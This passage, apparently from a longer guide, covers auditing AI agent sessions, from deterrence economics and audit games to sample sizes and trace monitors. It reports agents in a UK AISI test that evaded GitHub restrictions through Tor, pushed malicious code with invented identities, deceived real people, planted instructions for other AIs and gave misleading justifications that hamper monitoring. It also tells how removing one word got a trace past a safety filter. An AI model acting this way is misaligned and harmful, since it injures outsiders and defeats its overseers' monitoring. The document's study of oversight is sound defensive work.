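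The approvals are harder to justify, because they again require permission before access, and a doctor with an unconscious patient can't wait for two colleagues to answer their phones. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose replacing the approvers with readings from medical sensors. The sensors report the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, and the system releases only the parts of the record that are relevant to that condition. In simulations with synthetic data, the system withheld most of the irrelevant material and released the clinically essential parts. Hospitals would need to see it work on real patients, because some emergencies don't show up in those three measurements.

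The shop could arrange something similar without sensors. When the agent needs the brother's record, it submits the customer's email and the order number. A program checks both against the shop's files, opens that one record for ten minutes and notifies the clerk. The agent can continue without waiting for her response, but she can review the session promptly. This works only if such notices are rare. If the agent triggered as many as the Norwegian figures imply for hospital staff, she would soon dismiss them unread.

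## How audit rates and penalties deter: audit games and Indonesian road projects

An auditor who checks only a small share of records can try to make up for the low chance of detection with a heavy penalty. Economists have a simple rule for how heavy the penalty must be.

### How large the penalty must be

The rule goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if she expects to benefit more from it than from any other use of her time and resources. In this theory, offenders need no unusual character or upbringing, because they differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose.

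For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this gives a short condition. Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *p* the sampling rate, *s* the audit's sensitivity and *F* the penalty. The violation does not pay if

*p* × *s* × *F* ≥ *g*

Suppose a clerk at the refund shop could sell a customer's details for $100. The shop audits 5% of sessions and detects 80% of the violations in them. It would therefore catch her 4% of the time, so the penalty must be at least $100 ÷ 0.04, or $2,500, to deter her.

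In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly thought a change in the probability of punishment affected offending more than a change in its severity. If they were right, a rare and heavy penalty deters less than the formula predicts.

Dislike of risk, by contrast, lowers the penalty needed. Suppose the clerk has savings of $3,000, and the value she places on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much she has. A penalty of about $1,730 would then be enough, because losing more than half her savings would hurt her out of proportion to the sum. But raising fines and auditing less can leave society worse off when people dislike risk, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008). Fine revenue falls, which reflects the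 burden of the added risk, and the fall can exceed the savings on enforcement.

Audits also make mistakes, which *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes among the complications of the basic theory. Suppose the shop's audits wrongly flag 5% of clean sessions. An honest clerk then also risks a penalty, and only the difference between her risk and a violator's gives anyone a reason to comply. With a false alarm rate of *f*, the condition becomes *p* × (*s* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*, and the penalty needed rises to about $2,670. The shop would wrongly impose that penalty in two or three of every 1,000 clean sessions. A shop that relies on heavy penalties and a small sample therefore needs to take a careful second look at each flagged record.

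### When the violator cannot pay

A clerk who has only $1,000 cannot pay a $2,500 penalty in full, so raising the penalty further would not deter her more. Her expected loss is 4% of the $1,000 she can pay, or $40, so the penalty deters only violations worth $40 or less to her.

The shop would have to catch her more often. Better auditors alone wouldn't be enough, because even perfect sensitivity at a 5% sampling rate raises her expected loss only to $50. At 80% sensitivity, the shop would need to audit 12.5% of sessions to raise it to the $100 she stands to gain. If she had only $120 to lose, auditing every session still wouldn't deter her, since 80% of $120 is less than $100.

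An employee may lose more from being dismissed than she has in savings, so an employer may be able to punish her more severely than a fine could. But the punishment is still limited, and that limit shapes the theory's best-known recommendation. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell 1991) explains that, in certain circumstances, the best fine takes everything the violator owns, because the enforcer can then save money by checking as rarely as possible. The paper shows that this advice generally fails when some people are richer than others. The best fine is then usually less than the wealth of the richest people, and may be less than the wealth of most people.

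The clerk's case suggests why. Once the shop audits 12.5% of sessions to deter people with $1,000, a $1,000 penalty also deters a colleague with $50,000 from the same violation, so a larger penalty for him would add no deterrence.

Taking everything for a minor violation also removes what economists call marginal deterrence. If the clerk would lose all she has for opening one extra record, the penalty gives her no reason to stop at one.

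### A violator who studies the audit plan

Becker's condition applies to one kind of violation at a time. An auditor usually has several kinds to watch for and too little time to check for them all, and a violator can switch to whichever kind the auditor neglects. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) analyses this as a game between an auditor and an adversary, with a hospital and its employee as the main example.

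The auditor has a list of targets, such as patient records that the employee might open, but can inspect only one. He assigns each target a probability of inspection and chooses a penalty *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The employee sees the probabilities and the penalty, but not which target the auditor will inspect, and commits the violation with the highest expected gain. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it.

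Blocki and colleagues let the employee see the auditor's plan because she might work it out by watching, or the hospital might publish it. They also argue that security shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret. The auditor gets a better result by committing to a plan first than he would if both sides chose without knowing the other's plan.

If *u* is the employee's gain from a violation that escapes inspection, and inspection removes that gain, her expected result from a violation is (1 − *p*) × *u* − *p* × *x*. The auditor loses something from every violation, and more from those he doesn't inspect, because in the model a regulator or a journalist uncovers them. He also loses *a* × *x* by setting the penalty, whether or not he ever imposes it. The constant *a* represents the harm a harsh regime does, such as making staff fearful and less productive.

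In a made-up case, a television presenter's record is worth 1.0 to the employee and her neighbour's is worth 0.6. The privacy officer can inspect one of the two records each day. For now, an employee who is caught loses the gain but faces no other penalty.

If he always inspects the presenter's record, she opens the neighbour's and gets 0.6. If he tosses a coin, she opens the presenter's and expects 0.5. He does best by making the two records equally attractive:

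1 − *p*₁ = 0.6 × (1 − *p*₂), where *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1

The solution is to inspect the presenter's record 62.5% of the time and the neighbour's 37.5%. The employee then expects to gain 0.375 from either record, the lowest he can make her expected gain without a penalty. Because she still expects to gain, she still has an incentive to break the rules.

| Penalty | Presenter's record inspected | Neighbour's record inspected | Employee's expected gain |
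|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 57.7% | 42.3% | 0.135 |
| 0.775 | 56.4% | 43.6% | about 0 |

Her expected gain reaches zero at a penalty of about 0.775 (exactly √(1.0 × 0.6)). If the hospital sets the penalty slightly higher, she does better to leave both records alone.

Whether the hospital should go that far depends on how much the penalty harms the hospital itself. If a violation causes the hospital an average loss of 0.5, preventing one is worthwhile only when *a* is below about 0.65. A moderate penalty may be the worst choice. With a penalty of 0.5, the hospital suffers the effects of a fearful workplace, but the employee still expects to gain 0.135 and so opens a record anyway.

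If there is a third record worth 0.3 and no penalty, the officer can leave that record uninspected, because the adversary already expects 0.375 from the other two. Blocki and colleagues prove something similar in general: in the best plan, a target is either as attractive to the adversary as the one she attacks, or it gets no inspections. But an officer who wants to prevent every violation has to cover the third record too, since it becomes the adversary's best choice once the other two are worth nothing to her. He then has to divide his one inspection among three records, and the penalty needed rises to about 1.18. If the maximum penalty is 1, no plan with one inspection can reduce her expected gain to zero, so the hospital needs more auditors.

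For a fixed penalty, a computer can find the best audit probabilities with standard methods. Choosing the penalty at the same time is much harder, because the penalty multiplies the probabilities and because the auditor's payoff can rise, fall and rise again as the penalty increases. The main technical result of *Audit Games* is an algorithm that finds, in reasonable time, a plan as close to the best one as the auditor likes. Earlier work was narrower; Blocki and colleagues cite Zhao and Johnson, who modeled hospitals' emergency overrides in 2008 and solved the game by hand for particular payoffs.

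### Several inspectors

Allowing only one inspection is a severe restriction. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) removes it by giving the auditor several inspectors, each of whom can check only certain targets. For instance, a manager may review only the people who report to her, and a specialist in financial fraud may not be able to judge a breach of privacy.

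These limits matter more than the number of inspectors. Suppose the refund shop has two reviewers, one for refunds and one for record lookups, and each can check one item a day. If there are four kinds of lookup, their inspection probabilities can add up to at most 1, even when the refunds reviewer is idle. Much of the 2014 paper covers how to find all such limits efficiently, so that a computer can solve larger games.

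The paper also allows a different penalty for each target. For the two patient records, the hospital could set a penalty of 1.0 for the presenter's record and 0.6 for the neighbour's, and inspect each half the time. The employee again expects to gain nothing from either violation. This is harsher on the more tempting violation and milder on the other than a single penalty of 0.775, and many people would consider it fairer.

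### Many claimants and a limited budget

A hospital's thousands of employees can all respond to the same audit plan. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study this situation in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. Their "agents" are people who claim benefits, apply for loans or file tax returns, not AI systems; economists use the word for any party that acts in its own interest. For example, Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit programme, requires applicants to have less than $2,000 in countable assets. Checking every applicant's assets would be expensive, so the agency must choose whom to audit.

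In the model, each claimant has a true status and reports a status, which may be false. Higher reports bring higher payments. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of report and the penalty for a false one. The claimants then settle into a pattern in which none could do better by changing only their own report. Several such patterns may exist, and Das and colleagues judge an audit plan by the one that is worst for the agency.

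Their simplest example has two payments, 1 and 2, and a penalty of 4 for falsely claiming the higher one. A person entitled to the lower payment gets 1 if she is honest. If the agency audits a share *p* of higher claims, she expects 2 − 4*p* from lying, which is more than she gets from honesty when *p* is below 25%. At exactly 25% she is indifferent, and in the worst case everyone in her position lies. The agency's payoff is then 0.25, compared with almost 1.875 at a rate slightly above 25%. The same caution applies to Becker's condition. At a penalty of exactly $2,500, the clerk loses nothing on average by selling the details, so the shop should set the penalty somewhat higher.

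Das and colleagues also prove that the agency can audit less often when the penalty rises. If the penalty doubles, half as many audits produce the same behaviour at a lower cost. In their simulations, the best plans audit high claims more than low ones and don't audit the lowest claim, because nobody gains by falsely making it. When audits are expensive and few people would lie, the agency may do better to pay some false claims than to deter every lie. Becker had also asked how many offences a society should permit, given the cost of preventing them.

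When an agency has a fixed audit budget, the chance that a false claim is audited falls as more people lie. Suppose 1,000 people make claims, half of them are entitled to a higher payment, and the agency can afford 200 audits, all of which it spends on higher claims. If everyone is honest, it audits 40% of the 500 higher claims, and lying is unprofitable. If everyone claims the higher payment, it audits only 20%, and lying becomes profitable. Either pattern can therefore sustain itself. Das and colleagues derive a threshold for the number of audits, which is 250 in this example. At or below it, no way of distributing the audits can rule out the pattern in which everyone claims the higher payment.

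An operator who audits only suspicious agent sessions has the same problem. If suspicious sessions double and the number of auditors stays the same, each of those sessions is half as likely to be reviewed. The operator would probably notice the increase, but each violator would face a lower risk of being caught while violations were spreading.

Das and colleagues find that an agency gains no advantage by waiting to see how many claims of each kind arrive before it sets its audit rates, provided that penalties rise no more than in proportion to payments and that no single claimant can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. This result concerns the overall mix of claims, so it isn't a reason for an auditor to ignore something odd in a particular record.

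### Audits of Indonesian road projects

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether people respond to audits in this way with an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each of which was about to build a road with money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than an average village government's annual budget. A local team bought the sand, rock and gravel and hired the workers, so it could steal, for example, by billing for materials that never arrived or claiming wages for people who had worked for free.

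Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. Olken raised this to nearly 100% in 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict so that neighbouring villages would have the same chance. Officials learned of the audit at a village meeting, after they had received the grant but before construction began. About two months later, the agency confirmed it by letter. During construction, the auditors also visited one village in each of these subdistricts to show that the threat was real, and read out their findings at a public meeting.

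Measuring theft was difficult. After construction, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with what the village had reported spending. Since some sand blows away on any building site, he built four short test roads to estimate normal losses.

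In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain they would be audited. The difference of 8.5 percentage points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points (p = 0.034). Using another method, he estimated an effect on roads of only 4.8 points. On balance, he concludes that audits reduced missing spending by about eight points, or roughly 30%.

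The threat of an audit, rather than any corrections auditors ordered, seems to have reduced the missing money. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already visited during construction had about as much money missing as those still waiting for a visit.

Raising the audit rate from 4% to 100% makes the expected penalty in Becker's formula twenty-five times as large, yet the amount of missing money fell by less than a third. To explain the small effect, Olken examined the auditors' reports. The auditors had found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most of it was procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a contract awarded without proper bids, and very little would have supported a prosecution. Villages with better administrative scores in the reports also tended to have less money missing in the engineers' survey, so the auditors were not simply corrupt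 or careless. They could often tell that something was wrong but could not prove who had taken what.

Even when auditors found evidence, the penalty was usually weak. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and the main threats were public embarrassment, repayment and losing an election. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in the audited villages in that group. This supports the theory's central claim that audit rates and penalties work together, although the 6% comes from a subgroup of villages and the experiment did not vary the penalty.

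The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had been hired, and some of the corruption may have moved into hiring. Relatives of village government officials were about eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project in audited villages than in others. For relatives of the project's head, the increase was about 14 points. By comparison, 30% of all households surveyed had someone working on the project. Officials may have been replacing stolen money with jobs for their families, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to build a road that would pass inspection. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because relatives of village officials were more likely to hold the better-paid jobs, but he doesn't regard the matter as settled. An operator who audits only which records an agent opens would likewise probably learn little about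 what the agent does with them.

Olken also invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending, so that they could help monitor it. This barely changed the total amount missing. It did reduce missing wages, probably because workers at the meetings could defend their own pay, while nobody had a similar stake in the gravel. An operator can expect complaints from affected people to reveal some violations, but customers will seldom know when an agent has opened their records needlessly.

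Each audit cost about $335, or $366 including villagers' time, and reduced theft by an estimated $468. The experiment compared only two audit rates, so it can't show how well a rate in between would have worked. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might deliver most of the benefit for much less money. The villages with a 4% chance are the closer comparison for an operator considering a 5% sample, and more than a quarter of their reported spending was missing. Every village faced some chance of an audit, so we don't know how much more would have gone missing without audits.

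### What has to be true for audits to deter

For audits to deter, a potential violator has to know the audit rate, or at least overestimate it. Blocki and colleagues build this into their game, and Olken used an announcement, a letter and a visit to a nearby village to achieve it. If the clerk believes the shop audits 1% of sessions when it really audits 5%, the $2,500 penalty counts for only $20 in her decision. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey discusses such mistaken beliefs separately. An operator can easily correct them by publishing the rate and the results of past audits.

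A penalty deters only if the person deciding whether to commit the violation cares about it. In the Indonesian road projects, village heads who soon faced re-election responded most to audits. A clerk whose employer pays her fines would have little reason to respond. When an AI agent commits a violation, someone else usually bears the penalty, and whether any penalty would deter the agent itself is a separate question.

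Finally, the auditor has to recognise the violation. Das and colleagues assume that this always happens and leave unreliable checks to future work. Under Becker's condition, if the shop's auditors recognised 20% of violations instead of 80%, the penalty for the $100 sale would have to rise from $2,500 to $10,000. A clerk who copies an address while handling a genuine refund leaves a record that looks like ordinary work. If auditors have almost no chance of recognising what she did, no penalty she could pay would be large enough to deter her.

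## How many sessions to check: the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs

The number of sessions an operator has to read depends on how common violations are and on what the operator wants to find out. Operators rarely know how common violations are, because they would have to read every session to be sure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did read every session in the summer of 2026, after agents in one of its tests acted against people who had nothing to do with the test.

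AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge in which an agent had to solve a task such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. Each run was one session. AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse classifiers to measure everything the models could do. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. The report gives most of the breakdown by model, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds the number of affected Mythos 5 runs.

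| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted instructions where other AI systems might follow them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

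AISI discovered the unsanctioned actions through an alarm, not a routine audit. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some went undetected for up to three days. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and a violation that didn't involve Tor might not have set off an alarm.

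AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring of each run.

### Why the rate does not carry over to ordinary agents

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, but an operator shouldn't expect that rate from an office agent. AISI tested the models in configurations that aren't commercially available. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the intended scope. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs with a correct prompt, so the fault explains only part of the behaviour. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

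The total also depends on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, and the other six models together in about 1%. In later AISI simulations, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. An operator who moves an agent to a newer model therefore can't assume the old violation rate still holds.

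An ordinary agent probably attacks strangers in far fewer than 8.2% of sessions. Small violations, such as the office agent's six needless lookups, could easily be more common.

### The chance of finding at least one violation

Suppose AISI had received no alarm and had read 20 of the 122 runs, chosen at random. The chance that the first run was unaffected is 112/122. If it was, the chance for the second is 111/121, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives about a 15% chance of missing all 10 affected runs. AISI would probably have found at least one, but it would have had only a 16% chance (20/122) of reading the run with the worst attack. A 5% sample would have been six runs, with a 59% chance of missing all 10 affected runs.

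The calculation is simpler when the sample is a small part of a large population. Let *r* be the share of sessions that contain a violation and *s* the audit's sensitivity. The chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions turn up nothing is

(1 − *r* × *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 5%, which takes roughly 3 ÷ (*r* × *s*) sessions.

| Sessions with a violation | Sample needed if auditors recognise every violation | Sample needed at 80% sensitivity |
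|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | about 35 | about 44 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 37,000 |

The total number of sessions hardly affects how many an operator needs to check, unless the sample is a large share of the total. It is for AISI's 122 runs, where 31 would have been enough instead of 35. An operator with a million sessions and one with a hundred million both need to check about 30,000 to find a violation that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor way to set the sample size for this purpose, because 5% of a million sessions is 50,000 and 5% of AISI's runs is six. Deterrence works differently, because a violator's risk of being caught depends on the share of sessions the operator audits.

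At ten minutes a session, reading 30,000 sessions would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Having people read randomly chosen sessions is practical for finding common violations, but to find rare ones, an operator needs software to do some of the reading or to choose which sessions people read.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor reads 300 random sessions and finds no violations. If 1% of all sessions contained a violation, a random sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. This follows the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* sessions without a violation.

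Even with a bound of 1%, an operator with 100,000 sessions a month could have nearly 1,000 violations a month and still draw that clean sample. If the audit detects only 80% of the violations in the sessions it checks, the bound rises to about 1.25%. At AISI, 20 clean runs would have proved very little, because as many as 15 of the 122 could still have been affected.

The same arithmetic applies to the five models with no unsanctioned actions. If their 44 runs are a fair sample of how they behave in this test, the rate for the group is probably below 7%. But each model averaged fewer than nine runs, far too few to show that any one of them rarely takes unsanctioned actions.

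Auditors seldom know their own sensitivity, and an agent's written reasoning can lower it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. An auditor who accepted this reasoning would record the session as free of violations.

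### Estimating a rate, finding an example, finding every victim

An operator that wants to estimate how often its agent breaks the permission limit needs a random sample, usually a larger one than it would need to find a single violation. For 95% confidence, it would have to read about 720 sessions to estimate a rate of 8.2% to within two percentage points, and about 150,000 to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value.

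An auditor who only wants an example of a problem doesn't need a random sample. One clear case is enough to show that the problem exists and often enough to start fixing it, so the auditor can go straight to the sessions that look most suspicious.

Sampling does not work for finding every victim. A 5% random sample contains about 5% of the violations, and an auditor with 80% sensitivity would recognise about 4% of all violations. AISI had to notify the people its agents had approached, so it needed the full list. Skipping even one run at random would have carried an 8.2% chance of missing an affected one. AISI reviewed all 122 runs, combining automated scans with expert reading. *AI Security Incident Case*, a post by the security vendor NSFOCUS, puts the total at over 212,000 messages.

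Anthropic faced the same task on a much larger scale after its models had reached the open internet during cyber-security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, one of which dated from January and was not found until August. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that a first review of 141,000 transcripts had missed that incident. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample would have had to cover about 53% of the 481 million for a 95% chance of including at least one of the four.

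One discovery can also justify a wider search. AISI then scanned old tests for similar behaviour, and had covered around 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Why to read whole sessions

An auditor could also draw individual actions at random instead of whole sessions. AISI's runs averaged more than 1,700 messages each, so 20 whole runs come to about 35,000 messages. Drawing the same number of messages from across all 122 runs would include part of every run.

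The auditor would understand much less of what she read, though. Opening a GitHub account, proposing a change to someone's code and commenting that the change looks safe are all ordinary actions. In the worst case at AISI, one agent did all three under different names, and its comment fraudulently posed as an independent opinion. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the sequence lasted 34.5 hours. Someone reading one message in six would have had little chance of connecting the accounts.

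Whole sessions take time to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 agent transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. An auditor with limited hours still does better to read a few sessions in full than parts of many, because reading more fragments won't help her count violations that she can't recognise from a fragment.

An auditor sometimes needs to read more than one session to understand what an agent did. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI found that later agents had discovered and used them. To understand those later runs, an auditor would also have had to read the earlier one.

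### Checking risky groups more often

An operator often has some idea where violations are likely, so it can divide its sessions into groups, called strata, and read a larger share of the sessions in the risky groups. Suppose AISI had suspected Mythos 5 from the start and had used 14 of its 20 readings on that model's 43 runs and the other six on the remaining 79. The chance of missing every affected run would have dropped from about 15% to under 2%.

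The raw result would then overstate the problem. With 14 readings, the auditor should expect to find about three affected Mythos 5 runs, and she would most likely find none among the other six. Three in 20 is 15%, nearly twice the true rate. To correct this, she works out the rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of all runs:

(43/122) × (3/14) + (79/122) × (0/6) = 7.6%

This is close to the true 8.2%. Each Mythos 5 run she read represents about three runs, while each of the others represents about 13.

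Because those weights are so large, a single reading can change the estimate a lot. If one of her six readings had been the affected GPT-5.6 Sol run, which had about a 1 in 13 chance of happening, the estimate would have jumped to 18%. An operator that wants a reliable estimate as well as a good chance of finding violations therefore has to keep reading a reasonable number of low-risk sessions. It should never stop reading a group altogether, because weighting can't make up for a group with no readings, and the operator's idea of what is risky may be out of date.

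### Many copies of one model

An office agent's sessions are more alike than the employees of a hospital, because the same model runs in all of them. If the model misreads an instruction in one session, it will probably misread it wherever the instruction appears. When a hospital employee opens her neighbour's record, that is little evidence that her colleagues do the same.

Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident suggest how strong this effect can be. The company repeatedly restarted the run from one point in the transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In AISI's original test, only 21% of Mythos 5 runs contained any unsanctioned action. Much of the variation between runs may therefore come from whether the agent gets into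 such a situation at all. Using several models would spread the risk somewhat, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in models from other developers.

Clustering doesn't upset the earlier figures as long as the auditor draws sessions at random from the whole population. The 15% chance of missing all ten affected runs holds however alike those runs were. It causes trouble when she takes her sample in batches, such as all of Tuesday's sessions or ten sessions for each of 30 kinds of task. The usual correction divides the sample size by

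1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of sessions from each batch and *ρ* measures how alike sessions in a batch are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.5, then 300 sessions in batches of ten contain about as much information as 55 independent ones. A clean result then bounds the violation rate at roughly 5% instead of 1%.

Even a random sample that accurately describes one month can be a poor forecast of another. The shop might read 300 sessions from March, when no customer asked about a present, and find no violations. In January hundreds of customers ask, and the agent makes the same wrong lookup for each of them.

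The similarity between sessions also helps the auditor follow up on a violation. Just as she would go through the other work of a clerk she had caught, she can search the agent's log for every session with the same kind of request, and she should expect to find the same violation in many of them.

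## Choosing and reading agent traces

To find rare violations, an operator needs software to choose what people read or to do some of the reading. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that does both. Rules that take little compute pick out actions that look risky, and a language model examines only those actions.

Despite the word "auditing" in the paper's title, the system is a gate, because it checks actions before they take effect and can block them. But most of its parts would also work on records of finished sessions, and its main test used such records.

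### Operations, reasoning and context

The system keeps three kinds of record, following a scheme from *AgentTrace* (2026):

| Record | What it contains | What the office agent's might show |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | What the agent ran and whether it worked | Opened a customer record successfully |
| Cognitive | The agent's reasoning and plans | "See how the shop treated earlier late returns" |
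| Contextual | Data exchanged with outside resources, and its source | The customer's details, from the customer database |

The reasoning would help an auditor tell whether the agent opened the six extra records to look for earlier cases or because it was following instructions in an email. But the reasoning isn't always reliable, and Zhang and colleagues note that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its auto mode classifier so that they can't influence the classifier's decisions. The system also assumes that nobody can alter the log.

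### The selector and the examination

Some of the selector's rules depend only on the pending action, such as a shell command that deletes files. Others match a sequence of actions, such as an outgoing message after the agent has read sensitive data. For the office agent, one rule might select any lookup of a customer who hasn't written in, and another might select any email the agent tries to send after such a lookup.

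A language model writes these rules. It starts with a single rule that selects every action that could change something or send information out. In each round, it studies examples of missed violations and false alarms, then proposes new rules along with new instructions for the model that does the examining. The system keeps a revision only if it raises the score

*J* = *s* − *f* − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀

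where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false alarm rate, *C* is the cost of examinations per session and *C*₀ is that cost under the starting rule. Zhang and colleagues measure cost in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge for language models.

The examining model receives the agent's task, its most recent records of all three kinds and a description of the rules that selected the action. It judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records that support its verdict. The system flags the agent after one verdict of malicious or three of suspicious. It then blocks the action, shuts the agent down and keeps the explanation as an incident report.

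### What it caught and what it missed

The main test used OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of simulated office tasks in which some simulated colleagues press the agent to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs by four older models. They kept only the runs on which a rule-based check of the outcome and a language model agreed about whether the agent had done harm. The final test covered 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe, on tasks that had not been used to refine the rules.

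| | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Examinations per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action examined | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Refined rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The refined system used 69% fewer tokens than examining every action and halved the false alarm rate, but it missed more unsafe runs. The starting version examined nearly three times as many actions as the refined one but caught only half as many unsafe runs. The instructions given to the examining model therefore probably matter at least as much as which actions it examines.

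The refined system's 72.8% sensitivity partly reflects refusals, each of which Zhang and colleagues counted as a detection. The examining model was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safeguards refused some requests because the traces contained harmful material. Of the system's 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal, and without them its sensitivity could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the safeguards refused a trace in which the task was to take screenshots "silently", then accepted it once that word was removed. Flagging a session when the examiner refuses to read it is sensible, but an operator that does so relies on filters it doesn't control.

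The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The 5.9% figure comes from four flagged runs out of 68 safe ones, and the refined system flagged 24.2% of 33 other safe runs in an earlier check.

Examining every action caught ten unsafe runs that the refined system missed. In five of them, the selector had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the benchmark logs only by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model examined the right actions but judged them too leniently.

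Zhang and colleagues also simulated two groups of agents, one holding a secret key and the other a database. The refined system caught all 20 attacks just before an agent requested the key or destroyed the data. The detection delay, measured from the harmful action, was therefore zero, although the paper doesn't report how long the agents had to wait for each examination. The system used over 80% fewer tokens and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, but 20 runs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues want future tests to include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, where false alarms are most likely.

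### What carries over to later review

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) points out that any program that monitors a live system can also audit a log. The auditor runs the program on the first entry, then on the first two, and so on. Later review can therefore use the same records, rules and examination as live monitoring, and loses only the ability to block the action.

In return, the auditor can see what happened next. When the office agent opens the sixth record, a monitor can't determine whether the agent will email the customer's details to someone else, but the auditor can check the next morning. Because no agent is waiting for the result, the operator can also use a slower model or run improved rules over last month's log.

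Review after a session ends may need less selection than review during it. Each examination in the benchmark used about 6,000 tokens, so reading a short session once at the end could well use fewer tokens than examining two or three actions along the way. Selection remains essential for long sessions and for operators with millions of sessions.

### Other ways to find the six lookups

Rules can also be used alone, without a language model. The hospital templates work this way, and so would a rule at the shop that flags every lookup without a matching email. Rules are cheap to run and consistent, but they catch only what their author anticipated. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts for the phrases "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find agents that had refused a task. The search found a few but missed others that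 had clearly refused in different words.

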